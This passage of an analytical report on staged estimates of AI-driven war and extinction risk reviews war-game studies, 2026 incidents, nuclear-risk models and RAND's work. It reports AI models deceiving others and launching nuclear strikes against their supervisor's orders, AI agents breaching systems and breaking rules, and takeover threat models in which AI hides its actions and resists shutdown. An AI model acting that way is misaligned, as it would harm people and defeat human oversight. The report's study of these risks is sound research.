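They take their vocabulary from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "likely or probable" means a chance of roughly 55% to 75%. Suppose the escalation rate is now 2%, and an analyst reads "likely to rise" as a 65% chance of an increase. The expected rate is 2.65% if the increase would take it to 3%, and 7.2% if the increase would take it to 10%. "Likely to rise" describes both cases, but the second makes the whole product almost three times as large. Using the 65% itself as the escalation rate would be a much worse mistake.

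Kempkey and colleagues use "somewhat likely" for several factors, but the term is not on the British scale, so readers have no agreed range for it. In all their judgments, they also assume that smaller states and armed groups will get hold of capable AI, but they do not forecast when. An analyst using their work in a ten-year estimate would need to add a stage for this.

### War games with language models

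Researchers have tried to fill the gap in the historical record by having language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues from 2024. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made military and foreign policy decisions for simulated countries. They could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model worked out the consequences.

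All five models showed statistically significant escalation early in the games, and some of the jumps were sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. Those models are long out of date, but in 2025 Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer ones. Some of the newer models deceived others without instruction or launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this.

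In a 2026 study at King's College London, three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) each played the leader of a nuclear-armed country in a standoff like those of the Cold War (Transcend, 2026). The researchers did not tell the models to escalate or to win at all costs, but the models turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) discusses this result.

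Nuclear use was rare in the first experiment and almost universal in the King's College study. Both the models and the scenarios differed, and a game that opens with a nuclear standoff gives players more opportunity to use nuclear weapons. Comparing the rates also requires knowing whether they count games or individual decisions, and whether they treat the use of one battlefield weapon the same as an all-out strike.

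A commentary in AI Frontiers objects, more basically, that these games are weak evidence about governments because no government would hand this decision to an AI. Elected leaders would face a public outcry, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military to suppliers found none for AI to make nuclear decisions. The commentary argues that AI makes *people* more likely to start a nuclear war, because it fuels an arms race, adds to misperception and enables weapons that leave less time to respond.

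AI could still influence a launch decision without making it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 nuclear command and communication systems, and that many other military networks feed information into them. AI is likely to spread through the surrounding networks over the next decade. Even a president who makes every decision personally may then rely on information that AI helped to produce.

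The war games provide evidence on only one part of one stage of the estimate, the chance that an AI adviser recommends escalation. The analyst also needs the chance that a leader asks for advice and follows it when they would otherwise have held back. Suppose AI advisers recommended nuclear use in 95% of crises, but the advice changed the leader's decision in only one of every 1,000 such cases. AI advice would then add about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of nuclear use in each crisis.

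### The incidents of 2026

Several real incidents in 2026 provide evidence on the first step of the path. In July, OpenAI disclosed a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face that occurred while OpenAI was evaluating a model. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident that month. Kempkey and colleagues list both as loss of control incidents, and Rendall and colleagues cite them as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules people set to constrain them.

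In another case, which Information Age reported in November 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The government responded by planning tighter rules for AI.

Between 11 and 17 November, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. Some people suspected AI attacks, but the Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to work to patch software flaws, many of which AI had found.

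None of these events led to a military response, but they are weak evidence about the chance of war after a major attack. The harm in Australia was small. The company responsible was from an allied country, and ministers heard about the breach three months late, so they never had to decide under pressure whether a hostile state was behind it. The November failures were a more direct test of how officials assign blame, and officials did not rush to accuse a foreign power. They might find it harder to hold back if the same failures happened during a standoff with China.

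There are also too few cases to settle much. An analyst who thinks each such incident has a 0.1% chance of starting a war would expect three incidents to pass without war 99.7% of the time. An analyst who thinks the chance is 5% would expect this 86% of the time. Someone who began by thinking both analysts equally likely to be right should now think the first has about a 54% chance of being right, and even this shift applies only to incidents of the same size. The cases are better evidence that AI agents will break into systems without being told to. An analyst could use them to estimate how often minor breaches happen, but estimating the rate of major attacks would require a further assumption about how much rarer they are.

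### From war to loss of control

War could make loss of control more likely in three ways, according to Kempkey and colleagues. Commanders who fear defeat might deploy an AI system before it is safe. They might also give it more access and freedom to act, such as by letting it issue orders or replace officials who are no longer available because of the war. Finally, outsiders might struggle to notice that a system in a war zone was misbehaving, identify it as the cause of the harm, or reach it and shut it down.

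Each of these has a plausible counterargument. A commander whose life depends on a weapon may prefer a slower but reliable one. Safety measures might barely reduce speed or performance, in which case being in a hurry would be no reason to skip them. Satellite images and AI-assisted monitoring could make war zones easier to observe. Kempkey and colleagues do not claim to know which effects would be stronger.

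They put no numbers on this path because there is little historical or experimental evidence about how conflict affects loss of control. They judge it by whether evidence or analogy supports each link, whether smaller wars add to the risk that great power wars already create, and how bad the result would be. They call it the most speculative part of their work and a priority for research.

This reasoning applies only partly to a great power war. In a smaller war, the path to loss of control depends on whether the combatants can get highly capable AI at all, whereas the United States and China already lead its development. But they also compete in peacetime, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that leaders may weaken safety constraints simply because they believe a rival could gain a permanent lead. Some of the loss of control that might follow a war could therefore have happened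 without one.

An analyst who needs a number can at least divide the stage into parts and estimate each one with and without war. In this invented example, the analyst estimates the probability that a great power loses control of an AI system within five years.

| Part of the stage | With war | Without war |
|---|---|---|
| The state has a system it could not control if it deployed it widely | 20% | 20% |
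| It deploys the system widely, given that it has one | 50% | 30% |
| It fails to regain control, given all of the above | 30% | 20% |
| Product | 3% | 1.2% |

The war adds 1.8 percentage points. Surveys provide a little evidence for estimating the first row. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But the question was not about war, so the answers can't be used to estimate the difference between the two columns.

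That difference depends heavily on how leaders behave. If war made them more cautious, and the chance of wide deployment fell to 20% instead of rising to 50%, the product with war would be 1.2%, the same as without war. War would then add nothing to the risk of losing control, even though regaining control would still be harder in wartime.

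## Estimating the step from crisis to nuclear war

No state has used a nuclear weapon against an opponent that could retaliate with one, so analysts can't use past cases to calculate how often crises between nuclear powers end in nuclear war. They can instead count how often events have gone part of the way towards nuclear war, then estimate the likelihood of the steps that have never occurred.

### Partial failures as evidence

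Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Stanford University, compares each year since 1955 to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Every toss so far has come up tails, and the way the coin fell also helps in estimating the chance of heads. Heads would seem unlikely if the coin had always dropped flat at once, but it wobbled on its edge in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

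The crash of a Concorde in July 2000 shows how this can work in practice. As Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, describes it, the accident had four steps:

1. A tyre burst after hitting debris on the runway.
2. The exploding tyre ruptured a fuel tank.
3. The leaking fuel caught fire.
4. The fire brought the plane down.

Concorde seemed extremely safe because none had ever crashed. But its tyres had failed between 10 and 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10% of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. Before any Concorde had burned, engineers could have estimated the chances of a fire and a crash from fuel leaks on other aircraft, adjusting for Concorde's airflow and sources of ignition. Suppose a tyre failed once in 1,000 flights, 10% of failures punctured a tank, 5% of leaks caught fire and half of the fires caused a crash. Engineers would then have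 expected one crash in 400,000 flights.

For the steps towards nuclear war that have never been observed, Hellman suggests looking at war games and at failures of non-nuclear deterrence, such as the start of World War I. In 2018, the head of US Strategic Command described a war game that ended in global nuclear war. Such evidence is a much looser substitute for the missing data than one aircraft's record is for another's. Crises also vary by degree, whereas a pump in a power station usually either works or doesn't, and the outcomes of crises depend heavily on human decisions.

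### Hellman's four-step model

In 2008, Hellman published a model of a single route to nuclear war, a crisis over Cuba between the United States and Russia. His course notes, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explain where each number came from.

| Step | Estimate | Basis | Running product, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a major crisis | 6% a year | Three events in 50 years | 6% |
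| Major crisis, given the event | 1 in 3 | One of the three events | 2% |
| Use of a nuclear weapon, given the crisis | 10–50% | Views of people involved in 1962 | 0.2–1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war, given nuclear use | 10–50% | Hellman's judgment | 0.02–0.5% |

*Brief Discussion of Asteroid & Nuclear Risk from paper by Hellman* quotes the appendix to the original paper, which gives the same final range. Hellman's later chapter gives the lower figure for nuclear use as 1%, but the calculation produces the published result only with 10%.

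The three events were the placing of US missiles in Turkey, which helped cause the 1962 crisis; Ronald Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again; and US plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. The number of events doesn't affect the result, because three events in 50 years times one crisis per three events is one crisis in 50 years. If Hellman had found six events, he would have estimated a 12% chance of an event each year and a one in six chance that it would lead to a crisis, which also gives 2% a year.

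The 2% therefore rests on one crisis, which is consistent with many different rates. A true rate of 0.5% a year would give about a one in five chance of at least one crisis in 50 years, and a rate of 6% would give about the same chance of at most one. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) argues that Hellman should have used ranges for these two steps as well. Hellman later merged them into a single rate of major crises, arguing that fewer numbers leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

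The people who managed the 1962 crisis disagreed widely about how dangerous it was. President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even, and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, feared he would not live to see another Saturday. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put it at about 1%. Hellman discounts Bundy's figure because Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and hardly considered that Soviet troops on the island might have battlefield nuclear weapons.

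It is also unclear which event Kennedy was estimating. If he meant full-scale nuclear war, his figure already covers the last row of the table, and multiplying by Hellman's extra factor of 10–50% makes the result too low. Hellman recognizes this and says he kept the factor to avoid seeming alarmist. If Kennedy meant any war with the Soviet Union, including a conventional one, his figure is too high as an estimate of the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used.

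Hellman calls the final range a lower bound because it leaves out every other route, such as a command system failure, nuclear terrorism or a crisis over Georgia. It would be a lower bound if the numbers for the Cuban route were right. But with Bundy's 1% for nuclear use and 10% for full-scale war, the model gives 0.002% a year, a tenth of Hellman's lowest figure. The missing routes may or may not add enough risk to make up the difference.

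### The later estimate of 1% a year

Hellman (2020), *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, later used a simpler method, which estimates the risk only to the nearest power of ten. Hellman argues that 10% a year is too high, because the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of avoiding nuclear war for 60 years. He considers 0.1% too low, because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. That leaves 1%, by which he means roughly 0.3% to 3%. At 1% a year, a child who lives to 85 has a 57% chance of seeing a nuclear war.

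This is twice the top of the 2008 range and 50 times the bottom because that range covers only crises over Cuba. Hellman already put the risk from all causes at around 1% a year in the 2008 paper, so he had not become more pessimistic.

Sixty years without nuclear war is good evidence against a risk of 10% a year, but not against 0.1%. The chance of avoiding war for that long is about 55% at 1% a year and 94% at 0.1%, so the record slightly favours the lower rate. To rule out 0.1%, Hellman's later chapter relies on the danger of crises. One major crisis in 66 years suggests about 15 in 1,000 years, and Hellman thinks at least one of those would probably lead to nuclear war. The chance of that is 79% if each crisis has a 10% chance of leading to war, but only 14% if each has Bundy's 1%. Someone who trusts Bundy's estimate therefore has no reason to accept Hellman's lower limit.

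Hellman adds that he has informally polled about 1,000 people, and that the vast majority agreed that 10% seems too high and 0.1% too low. But few of them could have had evidence that he lacked.

### Fourteen routes to nuclear war

Baum and colleagues at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute tried to include the routes that Hellman's model leaves out. They define nuclear war as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons and describe 14 scenarios.

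In six of these scenarios, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack and decides to strike first. The trigger can be a conventional war fought directly by a nuclear-armed state, a proxy war, or a crisis without fighting. Each can escalate deliberately or against leaders' wishes, as when conventional attacks unintentionally threaten the other side's nuclear forces.

In the other eight scenarios, a state wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack and responds with nuclear weapons. Four begin with a real nuclear explosion that no government intended as an act of war: an unauthorized detonation, a terrorist bomb, an accident at home, or an accident abroad. The other four begin with a false alarm caused by a military exercise, a harmless event such as the launch of a scientific rocket, human error, or a technical fault.

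The overall rate of nuclear war is then:

rate of threats × P(first strike given a threat) + rate of false beliefs × P(launch given a false belief)

High tension between states can increase all four quantities. Doubling each of them would quadruple the rate of nuclear war. The formula 1 − e^(−rate × years) converts a constant annual rate into a probability over several years. At a rate of 5% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in ten years is 39%, which is lower than the 50% given by multiplying 5% by ten.

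Baum and colleagues also collected 60 historical incidents, including the atomic bombings of 1945. In 1960, a new US warning system reported the rising moon as a Soviet missile attack. In 1962, a bear at an air defence site in Minnesota set off an intruder alarm, which mistakenly triggered a launch alarm at a base in Wisconsin, and nuclear bombers headed for the runway.

Yet the researchers give no probabilities. They say such estimates would require considerable guesswork and would probably be quite mistaken, because analysts would first have to judge how close each incident came to nuclear war. The number of incidents in a category also can't serve as its rate, because the researchers searched some categories more thoroughly than others and found more about the United States, which is relatively open about its past.

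Small choices about classification also matter when there are so few cases. Baum and colleagues list no near-accidents with nuclear weapons on foreign soil. But they include the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed US bomber at Thule in Greenland, which is Danish territory, under accidents on home soil. Reclassifying that crash would increase the foreign category from zero cases to one.

A narrower model traces false alarms up the US chain of command. Officials first discuss what the missile displays show, then assess the threat, and finally hold a conference that includes a briefing for the president. Analysts can count how many alarms reach each level. In March 1980, a missile from a Soviet submarine exercise seemed to be heading for the United States, and officials assessed the threat but did not hold the final conference. A false alarm is probably more dangerous during a crisis, but there is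 little evidence on this. An appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes the Cuban missile crisis as the main case in which US strategic forces went on significantly higher alert.

### The dispute over the submarine B-59

Lewis and colleagues, in a 2014 report for the British think tank Chatham House, argue that the world has been lucky and that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. *"On the Brink"—Really?* (Tertrais, 2017) examines 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concludes that none came very close to nuclear war, because the people in charge of nuclear weapons were almost always careful.

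The case of the Soviet submarine B-59 shows why people can disagree about the same history. On about 27 October 1962, US ships near Cuba dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The submarine had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, and its crew did not know whether war had begun. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo.

In one account of what happened next, Vasili Arkhipov, the second captain, refused to allow the launch although two other officers wanted it. But the submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky and that the crew never came close to firing deliberately, although an accident was possible. Sources also disagree on whether the crew had the authority to fire without orders from Moscow.

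Better records might settle these points without ending the dispute. If Arkhipov did stop the launch, Lewis and colleagues can say that the world was lucky to have him on board. Tertrais can reply that the officers talked it over and chose not to fire, as responsible officers usually do. Deciding between them would require knowing how often other crews in the same position would have fired.

Hellman suggests a chance of around 25% that the crew would use the torpedo, since one of the two officers involved wanted to. He reasons similarly about a standoff between NATO and Russian troops at Pristina airport in 1999, when a British general refused an American general's order because he feared it would start a war. Hellman suggests a 50% chance that the British general would have agreed with the American, because one of the two thought the risk worth taking. He thus derives 25% in one case and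 50% in the other from the same split of one officer out of two, and two people are too few to show how officers in general behave.

The B-59 was only one of several dangers in the crisis. On the same day, a US spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and fighters with nuclear missiles took off to protect it. Soviet forces shot down another spy plane over Cuba, and some of Kennedy's advisers were pressing for an invasion, which Soviet forces might have resisted with nuclear weapons on the beaches. If each of these four dangers independently had a 5% chance of leading to nuclear use, the overall chance would be 19%, within Hellman's range. If each had a 1% chance, the overall chance would be 4%, much closer to Bundy's figure.

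Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, likewise finds that the evidence about the submarine could support either Kennedy's estimate or Bundy's. Neither man knew about the torpedo when he made his estimate. But both could have allowed for incidents of this kind, so learning about the real one might not have changed their estimates.

### How far to trust the methods

Asking more experts has not produced agreement. In 2005, the office of US Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 experts for the chance of an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world within ten years. Scouras reports that their answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Only 18 experts chose the most common range, 1–9%, so most of them must have been wrong whatever the true figure was. The question also covered terrorism, so the answers are unsuitable for estimating a stage about war between states.

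Scouras considers all the published estimates questionable because they differ so widely and rest on intuition or simple analysis. He notes that people's guesses tend to be either 1% or 50%, which suggests that intuition is too coarse to distinguish much between small and large risks. Hellman says Scouras persuaded him to estimate only the order of magnitude for now, and warned that a more detailed analysis would need great care to keep bias out of its conclusion.

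The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) reviews both of Hellman's approaches. The four-step model is a form of probabilistic risk assessment, which the report describes as having a clear structure and giving numerical results that show their uncertainty. The main difficulties are identifying the scenarios and assessing their probabilities and consequences. The report describes the order-of-magnitude method as intuitive but not yet widely tested, and subject to the usual problems of expert judgment.

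The National Academies suggest that narrower questions, such as whether the communications that control nuclear forces work as intended, may be more useful to decision makers. An analyst estimating the risk of extinction also has to answer broader questions, but can use the answers to narrow ones within a stage. For instance, test records for a warning system could support an estimate of how often it produces false alarms, but the analyst would still have to judge how a frightened president would respond to one.

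### Using the numbers for a crisis begun by AI

For a path that begins with an AI-enabled attack, the analyst needs the chance that the attack leads to a major crisis, that the crisis leads to nuclear use, and that nuclear use leads to full-scale war, rather than Hellman's annual rates. If the chance of a crisis were 20% (an invented figure) and Hellman's range of 10–50% still applied to each of the two later steps, the chance of full-scale war given the attack would be between 0.2% and 5%.

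Hellman's one in three is a poor source for the chance of a crisis, because all three of his initiating events were open acts or plans of a known government. Baum and colleagues' discussion of nuclear terrorism is a closer comparison for an attack of uncertain origin. They describe how a state could blame a rival for carrying out the attack, helping the terrorists or failing to stop them. Governments usually identify who was behind a large terrorist attack, but they might not do so before leaders decide how to respond.

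The range for nuclear use also comes from a particular kind of crisis. Kennedy at first favoured air strikes on the missiles in Cuba, but he switched to a blockade during the six days he kept their discovery secret. An attack that blacked out cities would be public at once, leaving leaders less time to decide, and AI could shorten that time further. On the other hand, two governments that both blamed a criminal group might back down more easily than Kennedy and Khrushchev did.

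An average over past crises could be far from the right figure, because some kinds of crisis are more dangerous than others. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) divides nuclear crises into four types, with different dangers. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of crises begin with an attack of unknown origin, and that 20% of these lead to nuclear war, compared with 2% of the rest. The average is 3.8%. An analyst who used it for an AI-enabled attack of unknown origin would underestimate the risk by a factor of about five. If crises of this kind were instead safer than most, the average would be too high.

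The rate can also change quickly. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares nuclear risk to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine and once a year during the war. By that estimate, an AI-enabled attack during such a war would add to a danger already 15 times its usual level.

Hellman's estimate of the chance that nuclear use leads to full-scale war is probably the easiest of his numbers to reuse, because by then leaders would be responding mainly to the nuclear explosion. It would still need adjusting if the original attack had damaged the communications they needed to stop the fighting.

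The method of counting partial failures carries over better than the numbers do. For each serious cyberattack or AI failure, analysts could record whether officials suspected a foreign state, accused it publicly, raised the alert level of their forces or threatened to use them. With enough cases, they could estimate how often one step leads to the next, just as engineers could have estimated how often a burst tyre on Concorde damaged a fuel tank.

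## Estimating the step from mass death to extinction

A full-scale nuclear war could kill most people and still leave billions alive. In a 2022 study cited in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review *Extinction of the human species*, Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, which would leave about three billion. An analyst whose scenario ends in extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors, including people who live far from any target, have stored food or can still grow some.

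Populations have survived enormous losses. By one estimate in the same review, epidemics that arrived with European colonists killed 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas, whose descendants live there today. A worldwide disaster that killed the same share would leave about 800 million people. Three successive disasters that each killed 99% of the people then alive would still leave about 8,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh calls total extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats in combination.

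### Immediate extinction, later extinction and recovery

A catastrophe could kill everyone directly. It could also destroy civilization and leave survivors who die out later, or survivors who rebuild. An analyst can estimate these outcomes separately and combine them:

P(extinction given catastrophe) = I + (1 − I) × C × L

Here, I is the chance that the catastrophe itself kills everyone, C is the chance that civilization collapses if some people survive, and L is the chance that the survivors of a collapse die out before they rebuild. If I is 0.1%, C is 30% and L is 2%, the total chance of extinction is about 0.7%, mostly from survivors dying out after a collapse. An estimate that included only the chance of the catastrophe itself killing everyone would be 0.1%. A forecast that stops at 2100 would miss most of the later extinctions.

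The formula leaves out cases where a catastrophe weakens civilization without destroying it, and a later disaster then causes extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world too damaged by nuclear war to divert an asteroid. That danger is tiny, because the chance of an asteroid more than a kilometre across hitting the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 120,000. A war that left states unable to stop an engineered pandemic, or to control their AI systems, could add much more to the risk of extinction.

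### Nuclear winter and food

Most of the deaths in Xia and colleagues' estimate come from famine. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years, so crops fail far from the fighting. Xia and colleagues estimated that even a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people this way. But Reisner and colleagues (2019) predicted that the fires would produce less soot, spread it less widely and have milder effects.

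Nobody has been able to test these models on a real nuclear war. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied nuclear winter and the collapse of civilization, estimated about an 11% chance that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a severe nuclear winter. Her estimate assumes that the main climate studies are right, so someone who trusts them less should use a lower one.

Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament had the same dispute, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the nuclear forecasts. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would. They questioned whether soot from volcanoes is a good guide to soot from burning cities, and noted that the results depend on the number, location and season of the explosions. Some also suspected that researchers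 who campaign for arms control might favour frightening models, though they could not tell whether the campaigning or the models came first.

Even a severe winter would probably leave survivors. Participants pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody has much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. Food stores would also last longer as the number of people fell. Suppose the world had enough stored food to feed eight billion people for four months. If it did not spoil, it would feed 80 million people for 33 years. In practice, much of it would rot, burn or be out of survivors' reach, but 80 million people would need only a tenth of it to get through three years.

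Resolving the dispute over soot could therefore change the expected death toll by billions while barely changing I, the chance that everyone dies in the catastrophe. It would affect C and L more, because a longer famine makes collapse more likely and leaves fewer and weaker survivors.

### Whether scattered survivors would die out

Rodriguez also considered what would happen if a disaster killed 99.99% of humanity and left 800,000 people. If they lived in 80 separate groups, and each group had a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them died out would be 0.9 to the 80th power, or about 1 in 4,600. With 800 groups, the chance would be about 1 in 3,100 even if each group had a 99% chance of dying out.

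This calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others', but a common cause could kill them all. If there is a 5% chance that a decade without harvests would starve every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, more than 200 times the figure for 80 independent groups. Analysts should therefore spend more effort looking for conditions that no group could survive than counting groups.

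Humanity's long past gives some evidence about L. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2019 study by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, survivors who took 1,000 years to rebuild would have at most about a 0.1% chance of dying out during that time.

The survivors of a modern war might be worse off than early humans. Many would not know how to farm or hunt without fuel and machinery, and they might face fallout or engineered diseases. Baum (2023) warns that the estimate leaves out how natural threats would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilization. But the survivors would also inherit books, tools, refined metal and crops that earlier people spent thousands of years breeding. An analyst who sets L at 2%, as in the example above, assumes that the survivors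 face about 20 times the highest natural risk over 1,000 years, and should be able to justify that assumption.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

An AI system trying to kill the survivors would be a different kind of threat from a famine. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, examines whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, but not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

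The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, more than 12,000 in total, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland.

They could not rule out extinction through disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but several pathogens together might come close to killing everyone they reached. The AI would still have to find and kill the people in communities that isolated themselves.

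The third scenario was deliberate geoengineering. Industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team thought people could adapt to ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving towards the poles, but The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this kind of geoengineering a "true extinction threat". The team was unsure what part AI would play in it.

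In every scenario, the AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that AI would still have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown, but that some agents have recently acted maliciously on their own. Even with all these skills, an AI could still depend on people to run power stations and replace broken hardware. Killing those people before it can do without them would probably end its campaign.

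RAND's findings suggest a very low value of I for a nuclear war that isn't intended to cause extinction. They are less informative about what happens afterwards. Each of the three case studies concerns a single method, although the report recognizes that an attacker might combine them. For example, a pathogen would not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear strikes then destroyed the remaining population centres. The report also warns that a collapsed society could face a high risk from the next natural disaster, even if enough people had survived to rebuild. But it does not work through a sequence in which an AI disaster leads to a war, a nuclear winter and then a pandemic.

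### Extinction after a loss of control

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, argues in its reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), that an AI would not have to kill everyone at once. The AI could first take control, which takes far fewer deaths, and then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. The reply cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million, or roughly one in 8,000, and led the country to surrender.

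In its reply, the Observatory also asks why an AI more intelligent than its designers would limit itself to the three methods RAND chose. It suggests that an AI could hire or deceive people to spread a pathogen, whereas RAND thought it would need capable robots.

A commenter objected that this changes the question, because RAND had deliberately asked about techniques that could kill everyone. Both questions matter for a staged estimate, since RAND's work bears on the chance of extinction while people can still resist, and the reply concerns the chance once they have lost control. An analyst whose path to extinction includes loss of control should not base the probability of the last stage on RAND's scepticism about nuclear weapons.

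Yet the Dutch example also shows that losing control does not make extinction certain. Most Dutch people survived the occupation, but the occupiers murdered most of the country's Jews. Each group's fate depended heavily on what the occupiers wanted. The reply gives good reason to think that an AI in control could cause extinction, but the analyst still needs a probability that it would.

That probability includes indifference to humans as well as hatred of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes an AI that changes the environment on a large scale for its own purposes, without caring whether people survive. RAND thought geoengineering could not cause extinction unintentionally, because an AI would have to hide such a large effort from people who could stop it, but the AI would not need to hide after a complete loss of control.

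### What the 2022 tournament implies

Forecasters in the tournament gave separate probabilities for catastrophe, with the usual 10% threshold, and for extinction, which meant a population below 5,000. Dividing a group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the chance of extinction once a catastrophe has happened. These are the figures for nuclear weapons by 2100:

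| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied chance of extinction, given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Experts in other fields | 8% | 0.19% | 2.4% |
| General experts on existential risk | 7.24% | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| Public | 10% | 2% | 20% |

The nuclear experts thought catastrophe was twice as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction more than seven times as likely, so most of the gap in their extinction estimates comes from the step from catastrophe to extinction. The institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. But there were only 13 nuclear experts, so a few different answers could have changed their medians a lot.

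The implied chances are higher for other hazards. For all causes, the experts' medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's results were 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, which imply a 30% chance of extinction given catastrophe. The superforecasters' medians of 9% and 1% imply an 11% chance.

The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%, according to a comment under the institute's announcement. Even if they had expected AI to cause every catastrophe in their 9% estimate, the implied chance of extinction given an AI catastrophe would be about 4%, twice the figure for nuclear war. If they had expected AI to cause half of those catastrophes, it would be about 8%. A higher figure for AI makes sense, since an AI, unlike a nuclear explosion, might go on killing survivors. An analyst who applied the all-cause ratio to nuclear war would get a number several times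 higher than the forecasters' own estimates imply.

The time span also changes the result. For nuclear catastrophes by 2030, the superforecasters' medians were 0.5% for catastrophe and 0.001% for extinction, which imply a 0.2% chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction. By 2100 the implied chance was nine times higher. They may have expected worse weapons later in the century, or allowed for survivors who take decades to die out. They also may not have been able to distinguish reliably between probabilities as small as 0.001% and 0.01%.

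A ratio of medians can be very different from the median of the forecasters' own ratios. Consider three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Second | 4% | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| Third | 20% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Median | 4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Dividing the medians gives 0.1% ÷ 4%, or 2.5%. But the median of the forecasters' own ratios is 0.5%, a fifth of that. Measuring the difference in the real tournament would require the individual forecasts. It would be better to ask each forecaster directly for the chance of extinction given a catastrophe.

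The ratio is also the chance of extinction given a catastrophe, while the last row of the report's first invented example was the chance given a nuclear exchange. Many exchanges would kill fewer than 10% of people and so wouldn't count as catastrophes. If half of all exchanges became catastrophes, and the smaller ones never led to extinction, the superforecasters' 1.9% would become 0.9%.

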